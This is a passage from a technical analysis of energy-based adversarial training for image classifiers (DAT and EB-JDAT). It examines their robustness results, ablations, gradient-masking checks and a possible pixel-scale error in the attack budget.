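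None of the reported runs diverged, including five with different random seeds on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Adversarial training of the classifier is partly responsible. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of all the logits with respect to the pixels, and let s be its largest singular value, which is the most that the network can magnify a tiny change in the image. Each logit's gradient is a row of J(x), and the gradient of the marginal energy is a weighted average of these rows with the sign reversed, so none of these gradients can be longer than s. For small perturbation budgets, adversarial training acts much like a penalty on s, so it limits all of these gradients at once.

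Yin and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by running the joint stage with and without attacks in the label term. The gradient of the true label's logit stayed bounded with attacks but grew by orders of magnitude without them. In DAT, the robust classifier keeps the energy trainable, whereas Grathwohl and colleagues had hoped that learning p(x) would make a classifier robust. The bound also offers a simple reason why adversarially trained networks have small energy gaps between clean and attacked images. If a network magnifies small changes in an image less, its energies also change less.

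### What DAT's energy measures

The binary loss makes training stable, but the network doesn't learn from it how probable each image is. If the contrast samples become indistinguishable from real images, the best estimate of the probability that any of them is real is ½. Since σ(0) = ½, the marginal energy is then 0 for every image in the support of the distribution, the region where real images occur. Outside the support, the energy is 0 or higher.

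Combining this with the label term determines the logits. If E(x) = 0, the exponentials of the logits sum to 1, so each logit equals the log of its label's probability. An image that is 90% likely to be a cat and 10% likely to be a dog would have logits of −0.11 and −2.30, and an energy of −log(0.9 + 0.1) = 0. An image that is certainly a cat would also have an energy of 0. So in theory, DAT assigns the same density to a typical photograph and a very unusual one.

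The derivation assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network, and a PGD search that always finds the lowest energy. Real training meets none of these conditions, and Yin and colleagues think that short PGD runs may capture some differences in density. Even so, DAT's results cannot show that an accurate p(x) makes a classifier robust, because its objective doesn't train the model to learn an accurate p(x).

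DAT's energy is also poor at detecting unfamiliar photographs. In separating CIFAR-10 from other datasets, where random guessing scores 0.5, the marginal energy scored 0.85 against CIFAR-100 and 0.80 against house numbers, while the same network's confidence in its top label scored 0.87 and 0.96. Energy did better than confidence only against uniform noise, scoring nearly 1.00 compared with 0.89. An adversarially trained network without the energy term did about as well as DAT when both used confidence.

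### DAT's robustness

All the results below use AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR and 3.0 for ImageNet. AutoAttack is a suitable test for DAT because DAT classifies with a single forward pass, without noise or refinement.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
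| | DAT, T = 40 | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| | DAT, T = 50 | 90.72% | 74.65% | 7.57 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial | 72.16% | 47.78% | 23.59 |
| | DAT, T = 45 | 65.76% | 45.94% | 10.73 |
| | DAT, T = 50 | 60.12% | 42.55% | 9.53 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| | DAT, T = 15 | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| | DAT, T = 30 | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-4 | Adversarial | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 |
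| | DAT, T = 30 | 64.45% | 45.84% | 6.23 |
| | DAT, T = 65 | 58.78% | 40.74% | 4.94 |

DAT greatly improves image quality and at best preserves robustness. Its 0.02-point lead in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.07 across its training runs. On CIFAR-100 it loses almost two points of robust accuracy and more than six points of clean accuracy, even at the lower setting of T. Longer PGD chains improve the images further but lower both robust and clean accuracy in every case. On CIFAR-100, going from 45 steps to 50 improves the FID by 1.2 but cuts clean accuracy by 5.6 points.

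The FID comparison with adversarial training is fair because both networks generate images by altering unrelated photographs. JEM's FID of 38.4 comes from chains that started from noise, which is harder. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Yin and colleagues report that DAT can also train from pure noise with the same clean and robust accuracy and still generate reasonable images, so its robustness doesn't depend on the extra photographs.

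An ablation on CIFAR-10 isolates the energy term more directly. When DAT used the same heavy data augmentation for all its losses, it reached 75.93% robust accuracy, against 75.73% for adversarial training alone. The FID fell by more than half, from 33.0 to 15.4. Milder augmentation for the energy term improved the FID to 9.1 and left robust accuracy at 75.66%. Yin and colleagues also varied the weights of the two parts of the objective:

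| Weight of the label term | Weight of the energy term | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 92.52% | 75.97% | 10.02 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 91.88% | 75.73% | 9.09 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 91.16% | 75.11% | 8.77 |

A heavier energy term slightly lowered robust accuracy. It should have raised it, at least up to a point, if learning the energy made the classifier more robust. Yin and colleagues suggest that the generative loss favours features suited to the original images, while robust classification benefits from features suited to heavily augmented ones. The energy term didn't help against ordinary image damage either. Across 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, DAT's average error was 19.8%, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training.

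DAT's largest reported gain came from training against L2 attacks, which its baseline had not done. On ImageNet with the more recent ConvNeXt-L architecture, DAT's robust accuracy against L2 attacks was 56.40%, 23 points above that of its adversarially trained baseline. But the baseline had trained against L∞ attacks, while DAT switched to L2 attacks in its second stage. When Yin and colleagues kept L∞ attacks in the second stage, DAT only matched the baseline against L2 attacks and fell slightly behind it against L∞ attacks, at 57.94% compared with 59.40%.

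### EB-JDAT's three terms

EB-JDAT (energy-based joint distribution adversarial training) starts from the finding that more robust networks have smaller energy gaps, and tries to close the gap directly. Jiang and colleagues model a clean image x, its attacked version x̃ and the label y together:

log p(x, x̃, y) = log p(y | x̃, x) + log p(x̃ | x) + log p(x)

The first term is the classification loss from adversarial training. The last is JEM's likelihood term, with samples from SGLD. The middle term is new, and it is difficult to define because attacked images don't come from a fixed distribution. They depend on the network, which changes throughout training. Jiang and colleagues replace it with a min–max problem:

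min over θ of the average of [ max over x̃ within ε of x of E(x̃|x) − E(x) ]

The inner search starts from a slightly perturbed training image and takes five steps to lower the joint probability of the image and its true label. The weight update is then meant to bring the attacked image's energy back towards the clean image's. The search uses the true label, but the paper defines the energies in the update as marginal.

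The printed equations for this update contain a sign problem. They give the gradients for log p(x) and log p(x̃|x) in the same form, as the energy of real images minus the energy of the other images. Minimising this difference is correct for SGLD samples, because training should raise their energy. But training should lower the energy of attacked images, so minimising the same expression for them would widen the gap that EB-JDAT aims to close. The algorithm adds the two gradients, so one of them has the wrong sign whichever direction the update takes. This may be only a misprint, which the released code could confirm.

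Jiang and colleagues built EB-JDAT on both JEM++ and SADA-JEM, which they recommend as more stable than the original JEM. Their best reported result on CIFAR-10 is 90.39% clean accuracy and 66.30% under AutoAttack in L∞. The introduction gives the AutoAttack figure as 68.76%, but the results table lists that number under PGD with 20 steps. The 66.30% figure is also consistent with the introduction's claimed lead of 10.78 points over the best adversarial training method, which scored 55.52%. The paper also reports AutoAttack scores of 35.63% on CIFAR-100 and 32.40% on a subset of ImageNet, which are 4.70 and 7.88 points above the best rival methods.

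It is less clear which network produced the FID of 27.42. The supplement lists it with 90.39% clean accuracy, but an earlier version of the paper gives the same FID for a network trained with an additional perceptual loss, which had 92.28% clean accuracy and 64.76% under AutoAttack. The three headline figures for accuracy, robustness and generation may therefore not all describe the same network.

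### Where EB-JDAT's robustness comes from

The earlier version also varies the weights of the three terms, using the model built on JEM++:

| Weight of log p(x) | Weight of log p(x̃\|x) | Weight of the label term | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | FID | Training collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 91.43% | 64.34% | 38.89 | No |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90.61% | 64.71% | 146.02 | No |
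| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 74.16% | 43.56% | 69.37 | Epoch 20 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 87.13% | 58.20% | 48.52 | Epoch 70 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 12.59% | 11.48% | 74.29 | Epoch 44 |

Removing JEM's likelihood term raised robust accuracy slightly, to 64.71%, but ruined the generated images. As in DAT, learning p(x) improves generation without making the classifier more robust.

The effect of the middle term is harder to judge because the run without it collapsed at epoch 20, when training had barely begun. That run reached only 43.56% accuracy under AutoAttack. A small weight appears to stabilise training, but a weight of 0.25 lowered robust accuracy and ended in another collapse. Jiang and colleagues describe the term as reducing the risk of collapse, so it may help mainly by letting training finish.

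In the later version, training with the adversarial classification loss alone reached 62.96% before it collapsed. The two energy terms together therefore account for at most 3.3 points of the final 66.30%, and some of that gain may come from the longer training they make possible. So about two thirds of EB-JDAT's lead over published adversarial training exists before either energy term is added.

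Ordinary improvements in training are unlikely to explain such a high starting point. EB-JDAT presumably inherits SADA-JEM's sharpness-aware optimiser, but AWP, a form of adversarial training that uses a similar idea, scored only 53.90%. Extra data can produce gains this large. One published method reached 63.35% with a million generated images and 400 epochs, and 67.17% with 50 million images and 1,600 epochs. But EB-JDAT used no extra images and trained for 100 epochs. Either its training setup is extraordinarily effective, or its test was easier than those used for the competing methods.

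### Checks for gradient masking

One way a test can be too easy is that the gradients mislead the attack. Jiang and colleagues looked for this in the JEM++ version of EB-JDAT by changing the budget and by using EOT:

| Stated L∞ budget | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 80.28% | 80.97% |
| 8/255 | 64.46% | 64.68% |
| 16/255 | 30.63% | 34.24% |
| 32/255 | 2.29% | 7.11% |

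Accuracy falls steadily as the perturbation budget grows and is close to zero at the largest budget, as it should be. More Auto-PGD steps also lower accuracy, from 68.43% after one step to 64.97% after 10 and 64.32% after 50. Averaging over randomness didn't make the attack stronger, so noise isn't causing it to miss many adversarial examples. These results count against severe gradient masking, although they can't exclude it.

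The attacks inside AutoAttack give a mostly reassuring picture with one clear anomaly:

| Attack | Accuracy of EB-JDAT on JEM++ |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 64.46% |
| Auto-PGD, difference of logits ratio | 65.29% |
| FAB | 90.52% |
| Square Attack | 70.72% |

Both versions of Auto-PGD did better than the gradient-free Square Attack, so masked gradients are unlikely to be the main defence. But FAB failed almost completely, leaving accuracy close to its level on clean images. Adversarial examples did exist, since Square Attack found them for at least 19.8% of the images where FAB did not.

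Slight randomness in the network, which defeated FAB on JEM-0, could also be the cause here. EOT would hardly reveal it, because randomness too weak to stop PGD can still undo an attack that only just crosses the boundary. Running the same images through the network twice and comparing the logits would be a simple check. FAB's failure alone doesn't raise the AutoAttack score much, but it leaves the ensemble with one fewer working attack on a kind of network that AutoAttack wasn't designed for.

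Jiang and colleagues tested EB-JDAT with transfer attacks, using adversarial examples made on a separate, adversarially trained network. EB-JDAT classified 39.06% of these examples correctly, compared with 64.46% under white-box Auto-PGD at 8/255. The lower accuracy under transfer would be strong evidence of gradient masking if the perturbation budgets were equal.

The supplement doesn't state the transfer budget, but the results for TRADES suggest that it was above 8/255. TRADES scored 22.57% under the same transfer attack, compared with 56.10% under white-box PGD in the main comparison and 53.40% under AutoAttack. Masking probably doesn't explain the low transfer score, because the white-box and AutoAttack scores are close. A budget well above 8/255 would explain both networks' results.

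The 39.06% accuracy under the transfer attack is not evidence for or against masking unless the attack's budget is known. Interpolating between EB-JDAT's white-box results of 64.46% at 8/255 and 30.63% at 16/255, Auto-PGD would reduce accuracy to 39% at about 14/255. If the transfer attack used a larger budget than that, the white-box attack was stronger at the same budget, and there is no sign of masking. If the transfer attack used a budget between 8/255 and 14/255, it found adversarial examples that the white-box attack missed.

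### The pixel scale

A halved attack budget would explain EB-JDAT's high scores better than masking does. It is also the likely explanation for the same team's L∞ scores for JEM++ and SADA-JEM. EB-JDAT builds on both models, so its attack may also have applied 8/255 on the scale from −1 to 1 without doubling it to match the wider range. None of the masking checks would detect this, because accuracy falls as the budget grows on either scale.

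If the scale was wrong, the result for a true budget of 8/255 is in the row of the budget table marked 16/255, where accuracy under Auto-PGD was 30.63%. That would put EB-JDAT on JEM++ about 21 points below standard adversarial training, which scored 51.69% under AutoAttack, instead of 13 points above it. Part of that gap would come from training, since the same mistake would probably have halved the training budget too.

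This is still an inference from the scores. If the budgets are correct, 66.30% is an impressive result for a network trained without extra data, even though the ablations show that little of it comes from the energy terms. DAT's results don't help settle the question, because its CIFAR tests used only L2. Running AutoAttack on EB-JDAT with images scaled from 0 to 1, and converting them to the network's own scale inside the model, would ensure that the budget is truly 8/255.
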